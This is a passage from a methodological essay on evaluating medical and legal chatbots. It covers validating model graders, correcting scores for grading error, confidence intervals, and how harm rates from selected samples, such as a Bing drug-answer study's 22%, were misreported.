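The 81.8% residual includes differences between answers on which the physicians agreed, as well as their disagreements, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. A kappa of 0.36 implies that two graders of the same case share roughly 36% of the variation. The criterion explains about 16 points of this, which leaves about 20 points, or about a quarter of the residual, for agreed differences between answers. The rest of the residual, about 60% of all the variation, is a mixture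 of differing views on particular cases and inconsistent grading. The two can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with genuine medical ambiguity, and 28.0% of those with missing context or unclear wording. The odds of disagreement in this last group were 2.55 times those in cases with no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on whether an answer is good when they don't know what the user meant than when the medical question itself is open.

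A rubric should therefore define in advance what counts as a good answer when a detail such as the drug's name is missing. This would probably reduce disagreement only modestly, since the uncertainty labels explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Validating a model grader

To validate a model grader, researchers can take a random sample of answers and have at least two experts grade them without seeing the model's marks. The sample should not include answers used to refine the grader's instructions, because the grader's accuracy on those probably overstates its accuracy on new answers. After validation, the grader's version and instructions should stay fixed. Pakull and colleagues added detailed rules to the instructions to improve their model graders, but all the graders became less accurate at rating.

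The sample used to check a model grader against clinicians also has to be large enough to estimate their agreement precisely. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with clinicians on clinical coherence in 24 of 30 assessments. That is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested its grader on 50 cases with 292 criteria. The grader's macro F1 against physicians was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between two physicians. The correlation between the grader's case scores and the physicians' was 0.54, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.71. The paper concludes that the grader is an effective stand-in for human judgement, which seems generous, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the grader's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in the physicians' scores. The rubric seemed to help, since a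 model that gave each answer a single overall mark reached a correlation of only 0.26.

A grader that works on one task may fail on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies and compared three leading commercial models with the physicians on five tasks. On three tasks, the best model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other, but no model did so on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude. The three models' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 17 points.

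Agreement can also vary between criteria within one task. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison with clinicians in which the best of five model graders reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends validating a grader separately on each criterion. A hospital should do this at least for the criteria about doses and emergencies, because a grader can agree well with clinicians overall and still disagree with them on these.

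Model graders may also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate that this bias shifts HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. They found it even with criteria that a program could check objectively. Buckley and colleagues looked for the same bias on four of their tasks and found no systematic sign of it, so it may depend on the task. A sensible precaution is to use a grader from a company whose chatbots are not in the study.

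That precaution doesn't help when a study compares chatbots with people. In Pakull and colleagues' study, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but one of the better model graders did so in only 66.3%. When the order of the summaries was reversed, every grader tested leaned more towards model-written text than human-written text, even graders that had written none of the summaries. Reversing the order changed between 17% and 34% of each grader's verdicts. Researchers who ask a model to pick the better of two answers should therefore always run each comparison in both orders.

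Combining several model graders reduces some of these problems. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But voting can remove a correct minority judgment. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tested whether chatbots give in to patients' demands, a panel of three models agreed almost perfectly with clinicians on the main outcome (kappa above 0.93). One of the three labelled 7.4% of conversations "avoidance", a rarer category, in line with the clinicians. The other two never used that label, so the panel's figure was zero.

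### Is it enough to match experts' agreement with each other?

Researchers often argue that a model grader is good enough if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since we would not reject a new pharmacist who disagreed with colleagues only as often as they disagreed with each other.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used three models as a jury in *MedHELM*, a set of 35 medical benchmarks, and compared the jury's ratings with clinicians' on 56 outputs. Of these, 31 came from ACI-Bench, which tests writing notes from conversations with patients, and 25 from MEDIQA-QA, which tests answering health questions. The table gives intraclass correlations.

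| | Jury and clinicians | BERTScore and clinicians | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 outputs | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| ACI-Bench | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| MEDIQA-QA | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The evidence is weak for Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The jury's score of 0.47 has a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.69, and the jury did worse than clinicians on ACI-Bench. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, also scored slightly higher than the clinicians overall, even though it can't be trusted to judge whether a dose is safe. Because the clinicians agreed so little with one another, matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

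A model grader can also agree with pharmacists as often as they agree with each other and still give scores that are too high, because its disagreements can all go in the same direction. Suppose two pharmacists disagree on 100 of 1,000 answers, with each passing 50 that the other fails. Their total scores are the same. A model grader might also disagree with each pharmacist on 100 answers, but always by passing answers that the pharmacist failed. Its score would then be 10 percentage points higher than either pharmacist's.

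Real graders make errors that lean in one direction. In *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three model graders and a panel of physicians applied the same rubrics, with 1,797 criteria in total, to 200 answers from one chatbot. Each model agreed closely with the physicians (AC1 of 0.81 to 0.83), but the physicians gave the chatbot 59.5% and the models gave it only 49.3% to 52.7%. Most of the difference came from criteria that award points, where the physicians were more generous. Because the study used only one chatbot, it can't show whether the models are equally strict with others. If they are, the scores are too low but the ranking of chatbots is still correct.

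In Afrasyab's study, the models approved 66% to 84% of the answers, which was too lenient by the standard of the stricter clinician, who approved 52%. The other clinician approved 70%, which is within the models' range, so the size of the problem depends on which clinician was right.

When Pakull and colleagues replaced the experts with a well-performing model grader, 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners in head-to-head comparisons changed, and the grader missed about 10% of the serious errors. Model graders may also fail on the clearest cases, since those in the study diverged most from the experts on ratings where the experts were unanimous. However, the measure used makes this result likely, because it penalises any deviation more heavily when all the experts gave the same mark. The graders' average error was slightly smaller on those ratings. All the models had openly available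 weights, and the best commercial ones might do better.

A stronger test compares both the model and an individual expert with the majority view of several other experts. In a similar comparison by Philipp and colleagues, the best model reached a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for physicians. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models judged whether summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa against the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also reports a favourable result, with a model and physicians agreeing 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852) when they sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories.

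The last two tasks were narrow and clearly defined, and model graders seem most trustworthy on such tasks. They are less reliable at recognising when they can't judge an answer. In Philipp and colleagues' study, seven of the nine graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of error, they can correct the total score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from epidemiology. It uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it fails:

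corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this recovers the true score:

(0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84

The raw score was close to the truth only because the chatbot's true accuracy happened to be near 80%, where this grader's two kinds of error cancel. At other accuracies, the grader makes good and bad chatbots look more alike than they are. It would give a chatbot with a true accuracy of 60% a score of 65%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% a score of about 91%.

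The correction also adds uncertainty, because the hospital has to estimate the error rates. If pharmacists grade a random 200 of the answers to estimate them, the 95% interval around the corrected 84% runs from about 78% to 90%. The interval around the raw 83% is only about 81% to 85%, but it doesn't account for grading errors. Lee and colleagues show how to choose which answers to check so that the corrected interval is narrower.

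Correcting a comparison between chatbots is riskier, because the grader may treat their answers differently. Suppose a rival chatbot answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly, but writes so convincingly that the grader passes half of its wrong answers. The grader passes 760 of its right answers and 100 of its wrong ones, so the rival scores 86% and appears to beat the hospital's chatbot. Correcting that score with the error rates measured on the hospital's chatbot raises it to 88%, further from the rival's true accuracy of 80%.

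*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this, using biology questions with known answers. Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler assesses graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For one grader, this figure was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. Researchers should therefore check the grader on a sample of answers from each model they compare. If the figure is close to zero, they need a better grader, because no correction will make the score reliable.

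### How precise a score is

A 95% confidence interval shows how far a score might be from the one the chatbot would get on all the questions in the sampling frame. If researchers repeated the study many times with new random questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score for the whole frame. The interval doesn't account for a faulty answer key or a badly chosen sampling frame.

Small studies have wide intervals. Suppose a chatbot gets 12 of 15 questions right. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 60% to slightly over 100%. The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values and works better for small samples. With p for the score, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96, it is:

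[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 15, this gives about 55% to 93%, so on yes-or-no questions the chatbot could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to excellent.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. If the hospital wrote five questions about each of 200 patients, a chatbot that misunderstood one patient might get all five wrong. Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect:

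1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within a group

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 1,000 questions then give about as much information as 455 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.3 points to about 3.5.

The same problem affects checks of graders. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with trained human graders on 95.37% of 3,864 criteria, with a margin of error of 0.66 points. The criteria came from only 216 sessions, or about 18 criteria per session. Even a correlation of 0.1 within sessions would widen the margin to about 1.1 points. Afrasyab's study, which had 50 answers from 33 prompts, handled this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the study's own data and measuring how much the result varies. Each sample drew whole prompts, so related answers stayed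 together.

### Repeated runs

A model grader's marks, like a chatbot's answers, can change from run to run. When Pakull and colleagues ran their graders three times on an error-detection task, the verdicts on the same text differed between runs 6.5% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the grader.

Repeating a run averages out this variation, but it isn't a substitute for adding questions. Suppose a third of the variation in the hospital's results comes from the chatbot changing its answers between runs, and the rest from some questions being harder than others. One run has a margin of error of 2.3 points. Five runs reduce it to 2.0, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.9. If the hospital wrongly treated the five runs as 5,000 independent questions, it would report a margin of 1.0.

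Repeated runs are more useful for finding unstable answers. With five runs, the hospital can count how many questions the chatbot gets right every time, sometimes or never. It can also regrade one set of answers several times to see how much of the instability comes from the grader.

### Comparing chatbots and testing many differences

When two chatbots answer the same questions, researchers should compare their results question by question. Suppose the hospital's chatbot scores 83% and a rival scores 85% on the same 1,000 questions. If researchers treat the scores as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of 3.2 points and looks inconclusive.

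But perhaps the two chatbots had different results on only 60 questions. The rival alone was right on 40 of them, and the hospital's chatbot alone was right on 20. The margin of error on the 2-point difference is then about 1.5 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two differ, gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time if the chatbots were equally good. If they had instead differed on 260 questions, split 140 to 120, the difference would still be 2 points but could easily be due to chance. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if a study publishes only the two totals.

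Making many comparisons also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. If two equally good chatbots are compared in 20 independent specialties, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. For a long exploratory list, it is often more suitable to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false.

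Borgohain and Mariathas used this kind of correction when testing whether physicians disagree more in some medical specialties than in others. An overall test suggested that they do (p = 0.005), but after correction, none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was significant. Without correction, about 15 would be expected to look significant by chance even if disagreement were the same in every specialty.

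Choosing the best of many graders has a similar effect. If researchers try six models with four sets of instructions and keep the combination that agrees best with the experts, some of its lead over the others will be luck. They should measure its agreement again on new answers before relying on it. They should also say which comparisons they planned before seeing the data, as Afrasyab did. Otherwise, readers can't know how many others they tried.

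## Choosing which errors to rate for harm

The hospital's graders marked 170 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers wrong, but a muddled brand name and a tenfold overdose each count as one wrong answer. To tell them apart, the hospital needs harm ratings, which are judgements of how badly acting on an answer could hurt someone. Rating harm requires an experienced clinician and takes longer than marking answers right or wrong. Researchers therefore often rate only some of the answers, and the result depends heavily on which ones they pick.

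### Four different rates

Suppose the hospital can afford to have pharmacists rate 168 answers. It randomly picks 85 of the 170 answers graded wrong and 83 of the 830 graded right. The second group is worth including because graders miss some errors and a true answer can still leave out a vital warning. The pharmacists find 17 severe errors among the answers graded wrong and one among those graded right.

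Each rated answer in the first group stands for two answers (170 / 85), and each one in the second group stands for ten (830 / 83). The estimated number of severe errors in the whole test set is therefore:

17 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 34 + 10 = 44, or 4.4%

In this two-stage sampling, someone grades every answer cheaply, experts rate a random sample from each group, and weights correct for the uneven sampling. The hospital now has three different percentages but still doesn't know how many patients the chatbot would injure.

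| Quantity | Hospital's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of answers graded wrong | 170 / 1,000 = 17% |
| Share of those errors that are severe | 17 / 85 = 20% |
| Share of all answers that contain a severe error | 44 / 1,000 = 4.4% |
| Injuries in use | Unknown |

Under CHART, authors should report on harmful responses, but a bare percentage could mean any of these. If the hospital announced that "20% of the chatbot's errors are severe", many people would think a fifth of its answers are dangerous, which is more than four times the estimated share. Pooling the two samples gives 18 / 168, or 10.7%, which mostly reflects how many answers the hospital chose to rate from each group.

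Rating only the answers graded wrong would find 34 severe errors, or 3.4%, and miss the ten or so among the answers that passed. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used a mild version of this design. Physicians answered questions about harm only for notes they had given less than full marks for accuracy or completeness, so a physician who overlooked a mistake would not have had to consider how dangerous it was.

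The number of injuries depends on more than the chatbot. A nurse may spot the overdose, the pharmacy may refuse to supply it, or the patient may receive it and be unharmed. The 4.4% figure comes from the test questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones nurses ask.

### Severity and likelihood scales

Many medical studies borrow their severity scales from hospital accident reporting. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five classes from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Mild harm requires at most minor treatment or extra observation. Severe harm requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens the patient's life, or causes major lasting damage.

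A finer scale is useful only if raters can tell its levels apart. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) has a nine-level scale for factual errors in general, but only six of the levels were reliably distinct in a pilot study of human ratings.

Raters in many studies also judge how likely the harm is. A single pair of severity and likelihood ratings can be misleading, because one answer can have several outcomes. Suppose a chatbot tells patients to double their dose of ibuprofen. Many would get stomach pain and a few would bleed dangerously. One rater might record "mild harm, high likelihood" and another "severe harm, low likelihood", though they agree about what would happen. Asking "How likely is severe harm?" avoids the problem.

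The chance of harm also depends on whether the user notices the error. Dahn, writing about legal research, points out that a lawyer will know to check an answer that states one rule for four paragraphs and the opposite in the fifth. If the answer is wrong throughout, the lawyer has no such contradiction to notice, and even reading its cited sources may not reveal the problem. Harm raters should therefore know who the user is and what that person is likely to check.

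### Who should rate harm

Raters need to know both the right advice and what happens to people who follow bad advice. Ideally, they shouldn't know whether an answer was graded correct, since they will probably look harder for danger in an answer already marked wrong.

Clinicians often disagree about harm, as the review of planted errors in HealthBench answers showed, so the rule for combining their ratings matters. Suppose three pharmacists each have an independent 80% chance of calling a particular error severe. At least two will do so about 90% of the time, but all three only about 51% of the time. A study that requires unanimity will report fewer severe errors than one that uses the majority rating, even from the same ratings.

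Language models can rate harm much more cheaply. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 medical answers. It also cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model was consistent with itself, so the models seem to have used the rating scale differently. Averaging their scores gives a steadier number, but it still depends on which models are on the panel.

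### Omissions and missing patient histories

A rater can see a false statement on the page, but to find an omission, the rater needs an idea of what a full answer would contain, and two good clinicians may disagree about that.

Omissions can still be the bigger problem. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) examined answers to 2,075 mental health questions and found hallucinations in 6.5% and omissions in 13.2%, so a study that looked only for false statements would have missed the more common error. The omission rate was highest, at 36.2%, for questions about crises and suicidal thoughts, where omissions could do the most harm.

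*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of omissions separately, from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky activity, GPT-5.2 got the maximum of 4, while the other five models got 1 or 2. A separate score reveals dangerous omissions even when a model makes few false statements.

The harm from an omission depends on whether the user can get the missing advice elsewhere. If a chatbot doesn't tell a ward nurse to check a patient's breathing after a dose of morphine, the hospital's procedures will probably cover it, but a relative giving morphine at home may have no other source of advice.

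Harm ratings also depend on facts about the patient that the question leaves out. Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain, and the chatbot gives the standard adult dose. The answer is harmless for most people but could severely harm someone with failing kidneys. A rater who imagines a typical patient will record no harm, while one who imagines the worst plausible patient will record severe harm. Both ratings are reasonable, so the study has to tell raters which patient to have in mind. It could also supply two or three patient histories for each question and report the ratings for each history separately.

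A chatbot could reduce the danger by asking about kidney disease first. The same problem arises in law, where models seem to ask about missing details too rarely. *LexPilot* (2026) gave three models questions from laypeople about Chinese civil cases, with essential details missing. The models told the user that details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and predicted the court's verdict anyway in 34.4% to 41.3% of responses.

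### Twenty answers about drugs

*Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, a study in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, shows how easily readers can misunderstand a harm rate from a selected sample. In April 2023, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs. They compared the 500 answers with the patient information on drugs.com.

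The answers had an average accuracy of 88.7% and a median of 100%. Of the 484 answers that the researchers could score for accuracy, 126 (26%) disagreed with the reference at least partly, including 16 that disagreed completely.

The researchers rated only 20 of the 500 answers for harm. Three of them chose these answers for their low accuracy, low completeness or apparent risk to patients. All seven of the study's authors, including the three who had made the selection, then rated each answer without seeing one another's ratings.

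They rated the possible harm as severe or fatal in 22% of cases (95% interval 10% to 40%) and mild or moderate in 42%, and chose no harm in 36%. They rated severity without considering how likely the harm was. On the separate likelihood question, 3% of ratings were "high" and 29% were "medium".

The 22% represents about 31 of 140 ratings. All seven raters may have thought the same four or five answers were dangerous, or nearly every answer may have received one or two severe ratings. The first explanation is unlikely because the raters' agreement was low, at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

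Weighting can't turn the 22% into a rate for all 500 answers. The hospital could weight its results because it chose answers at random within each group, but the other 480 answers in this study had no known chance of selection. If none of those 480 was severely harmful, the rate for the full set would be about 0.9% (22% of 20, or 4.4 answers in 500). If 2% of them were, the rate would be 2.8%. The study's data are consistent with either rate.

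Andrikyan and colleagues call the 20 answers a preselected subset in their abstract, and they write that they were not trying to quantify risk across all the answers. Selecting the worst answers is a good way to learn how a chatbot fails. For instance, the chatbot said that 295 drugs interact with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and that some of these interactions can be life-threatening. The researchers worried that such an answer might frighten patients into stopping their treatment, a risk that an accuracy score would miss.

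### How others quoted the 22%

The BMJ Group press release, which M3 India reposted as *Don't rely on AI chatbots for accurate safe drug information*, explained the selection. But it then gave the 22% as a share of "these chatbot answers", which a hurried reader could take to mean all 500.

Other summaries left out the fact that only selected answers were rated for harm. *AI chatbots can give medical advice that could lead to death*, on a diabetes website, says that one in five of the chatbot's answers to common drug questions could trigger death or severe harm. The headline of TechRepublic's *AI Medical Advice Risks* refers to a "22% Harm Rate with Copilot Use", which sounds like the share of users who were injured. The Star's *Ask Dr Chatbot?* (2024) says that around a third of the replies could lead to harm, presumably because 32% of the ratings gave a medium or high likelihood of harm.

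The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 838* has two further errors. It changes "moderate or mild" harm to "moderate to severe". It also states that Copilot was accurate only 54% of the time, but that figure is the share of ratings in which a rater judged one of the 20 selected answers consistent with scientific consensus.

Authors could make such mistakes less likely by stating the harm rate and how they chose the answers in the same sentence: "Of 500 answers, we chose 20 that looked worst, and 22% of the ratings of those 20 were for severe harm or death." A journalist would then find it harder to quote the 22% without mentioning how the answers were chosen.

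### Every sentence in 450 clinical notes

Harm ratings are rare in research on medical summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for that field, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, avoided the selection problem by checking all of the model's output. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock medical appointments, across 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

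| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per 100 notes (calculated) | 19 | 64 |

The two error rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate is the share of note sentences that the transcript doesn't support, while the omission rate is the share of transcript sentences that are relevant but missing from the note. The transcripts presumably contain greetings and small talk, which no note should include. If half of the transcript sentences were irrelevant, the omission rate among the relevant ones would double to 6.9%.

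Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect patients' care, since a larger share of hallucinations were major. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that a doctor who uses the notes would encounter more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Which problem looks worse depends on whether we measure the share of errors that are major or the number of major errors per note.

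The totals also combine good and bad methods. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of facts, and the 25 resulting notes contained 25 major hallucinations, 30% of the study's total. One of the best methods produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

The paper compares these results favourably with an earlier study, in which notes written by people had an average of one error and four omissions. The first method had 0.4 major omissions per note, but it also had 74 minor omissions across all its notes, for a total of about 3.4 per note. The second method's total was about 2.2 per note. Both totals are below the earlier study's four, but by much less than the major omissions alone would suggest, and the two studies may not have counted omissions in the same way.

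For the major errors, the researchers then combined severity with likelihood, following methods used for medical devices. Severity depends partly on how many patients are affected, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". This differs from the doctors' use of "major" to describe errors. Likelihood means how often a type of error appears in the notes, whereas Andrikyan and colleagues used the word for the chance that a patient who follows an answer comes to harm. A hospital needs both figures, because an error in one note in 200 would count as very unlikely on the researchers' likelihood scale even if it killed half of the patients affected.

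All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing product they were improving, and two of them scored the errors' effect on safety. A vendor has good reasons to test its product this way, but independent raters would make the severity scores more convincing.

### Rating medical actions in advance

In the NOHARM benchmark, physicians rate possible actions before any model answers, which reverses the usual order. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, the researchers used language models to list good and bad actions that someone might recommend, then merged duplicates. This left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic.

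Three physicians independently rated each action on a nine-point scale. An action scores 9 if omitting it could cause severe harm, and 1 if doing it could cause severe harm. Scores near 5 are for actions of uncertain value. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians agree, and otherwise drops to a lower level. The benchmark can then score any number of models without new harm ratings, and the physicians can't favour a model because they never see the models' answers. But the method depends on the list containing every action that matters.

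The first version of the study tested 31 models, which made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. They would have made up 63.9% if the models had chosen actions at random, so the high share of omissions is partly due to the mix of actions on the list.

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that offered only reassurance. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the roughly 40 made by the worst models. But its errors were spread over about 29 of the 100 cases, so it put more patients at risk than any model did. Reporting only the total number of errors would have made offering nothing but reassurance look safer than using the worst models.

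The paper gives the highest rate as 22.2%, with a 95% interval from 21.6% to 22.8%. That interval is far too narrow for 100 independent cases, for which a Wilson interval would run from about 15% to 31%. It probably reflects repeated runs on the same cases.

Wu and colleagues have since updated the study, and the 2026 version deals with this problem by resampling whole cases to calculate its intervals. According to *No-Harm-Jury*, the 2026 version covers 20 models and four clinical AI tools, with potentially severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. The researchers changed both the models and the scoring, so the rise from 22.2% doesn't show that models have become more dangerous.

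The update weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24 in its main score. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the resulting ranking of models was stable, so the ratio doesn't mean that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. They also acknowledge that their model grader is strict and often counts an action as omitted when the answer only implies it.

In a randomised study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with AI help and some without. Access to AI improved the plans' scores, though many physicians made little use of it. The plans were for benchmark cases, so the scores measure the quality of written advice, not patient outcomes.

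The update says that its harm rates describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of real clinical events. Press coverage of the first version was less careful. The headline of PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* puts the errors at 22% of cases. The article says "up to 22.2%", but it also says the models produced severely harmful recommendations, when most of the severe errors were recommendations the models failed to make.

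### The consequences of legal errors

Legal researchers have begun to examine harm, but their measures are less developed. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built test questions from 65 court cases in which someone without a licence had practised law. Four attorneys reviewed 40 of the resulting chatbot conversations (120 responses) on immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. The attorneys found incomplete and dangerous advice, often because the chatbot hadn't asked for essential facts. Escher and colleagues warn that following such advice could lead to deportation, the loss of a home or the separation of a family.

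The study also classified 58.4% of 26,910 responses as the kind of advice that courts reserve for lawyers. That figure includes good advice, so it isn't a harm rate or an error rate.

Some legal severity scales don't measure consequences. *HalluDetect* (2025) grades a legal chatbot's errors by degree, up to degree 5, "critical". A slightly wrong phone number is degree 4, but any phone number missing from the chatbot's source material is degree 5, even if it is common knowledge. A correct number could therefore count as a worse error than a wrong one. The scale suits testing whether a chatbot sticks to its sources, but a high score doesn't mean that the error would harm the user.

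*Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models can identify how a later court treated an earlier case. It places the possible treatments on a scale from 1, for a neutral mention, to 5, for a ruling that invalidates the case, and reports each model's average error in levels. The best model's average error was 0.39. Over 1,000 cases, that could mean about 390 errors of one level, or about 98 cases in which the model confused an invalidated precedent with a neutral mention. The difference would matter a great deal to a lawyer, so the full distribution of errors would be more useful than the average.

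Legal harm also depends on facts that the question may not contain. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. It is 60, because the opponent is a federal agency. If a chatbot says 30 on the tenth day, the person may just file early, but on the fortieth day the same answer may lead them to give up an appeal that is still possible. The paper proposes giving an answer no credit for how it handled a high-risk question if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law. A grader can apply that rule without knowing how many days have passed, but the rule doesn't measure how much harm the answer would do.

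Evidence about what happens to people who use legal chatbots is weak. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. Among posts that described false or invented legal information, 10% reported a bad outcome and 15% a good one. Nobody verified the outcomes, and people with dramatic stories may be more likely to post.

The scientific benchmarks in earlier sections, such as FrontierScience and Humanity's Last Exam, score answers for correctness but do not rate the consequences of errors. A wrong answer about how to store a reactive chemical could injure someone, while one about what snakeflies eat probably couldn't. Researchers could adapt the medical scales for questions about laboratory work and rate wasted money and misleading publications as separate kinds of harm.

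### What one severe error, or none, can show

The hospital's estimate of 44 severe errors depends heavily on one answer. The pharmacists found only one severe error among the 83 passed answers they rated, and it accounts for ten of the 44. The estimate would have been 3.4% if the random sample had missed that answer, and 5.4% if the sample had included another like it.

An exact 95% interval for the number of severe errors among the 830 passed answers is 1 to about 51. Even if the estimate of 34 severe errors in the other group were exactly right, the total could be from 35 to about 85, or 3.5% to 8.5% of the test set. That estimate is also uncertain by about ten in either direction.

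The best remedy is to rate more of the passed answers. If the pharmacists rated 332 of them and found four severe errors, the estimate for all the passed answers would still be ten, but the interval would shrink to roughly 4 to 22. The hospital could also rate a larger share of the passed answers that mention a dose than of those that don't. It would then need a separate weight for each group.

Finding no severe errors can be even more misleading. If a study finds none in *n* independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the rule of three). At a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no severe errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 answers, a study would find no severe errors about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049).

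| Independent answers, with no severe errors | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A 1% rate would mean 100 severe errors in every 10,000 questions. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the method with no major omissions produced only 25 notes, so as many as 12% of its notes could plausibly have a major omission. The true figure may be higher, since the researchers refined their prompts by comparing results on the same consultations.

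The rule also holds only if the answers are independent. NOHARM's updated version has 1,100 items, made up of 100 original cases and ten variants of each. Results within a case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85), so by the design effect from the previous section, the 1,100 items are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent ones. If a model made no severe errors, the highest plausible rate would therefore be about 1.6% to 2.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,100 independent items.

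Finally, the rule assumes the raters recognise every severe error. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in 300 answers is compatible with a rate of about 1.25%. The hospital could estimate the share they catch by slipping a few answers with known dangerous errors in among those the pharmacists rate, as long as it leaves these out of the final count.

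## Reporting the study: TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and their counterparts

The hospital's pharmacists found severe errors in 18 of the 168 answers they rated. Readers can estimate the rate for all 1,000 answers only if the authors state how they chose the 168. Reporting guidelines are meant to prevent such omissions. Each is a checklist of what authors should report, usually with a column for the page where each item appears, and many medical journals refer to them in their instructions to authors.

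Two guidelines from 2025 cover most studies that ask a language model medical questions. TRIPOD-LLM covers nearly any biomedical study of a language model, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice.
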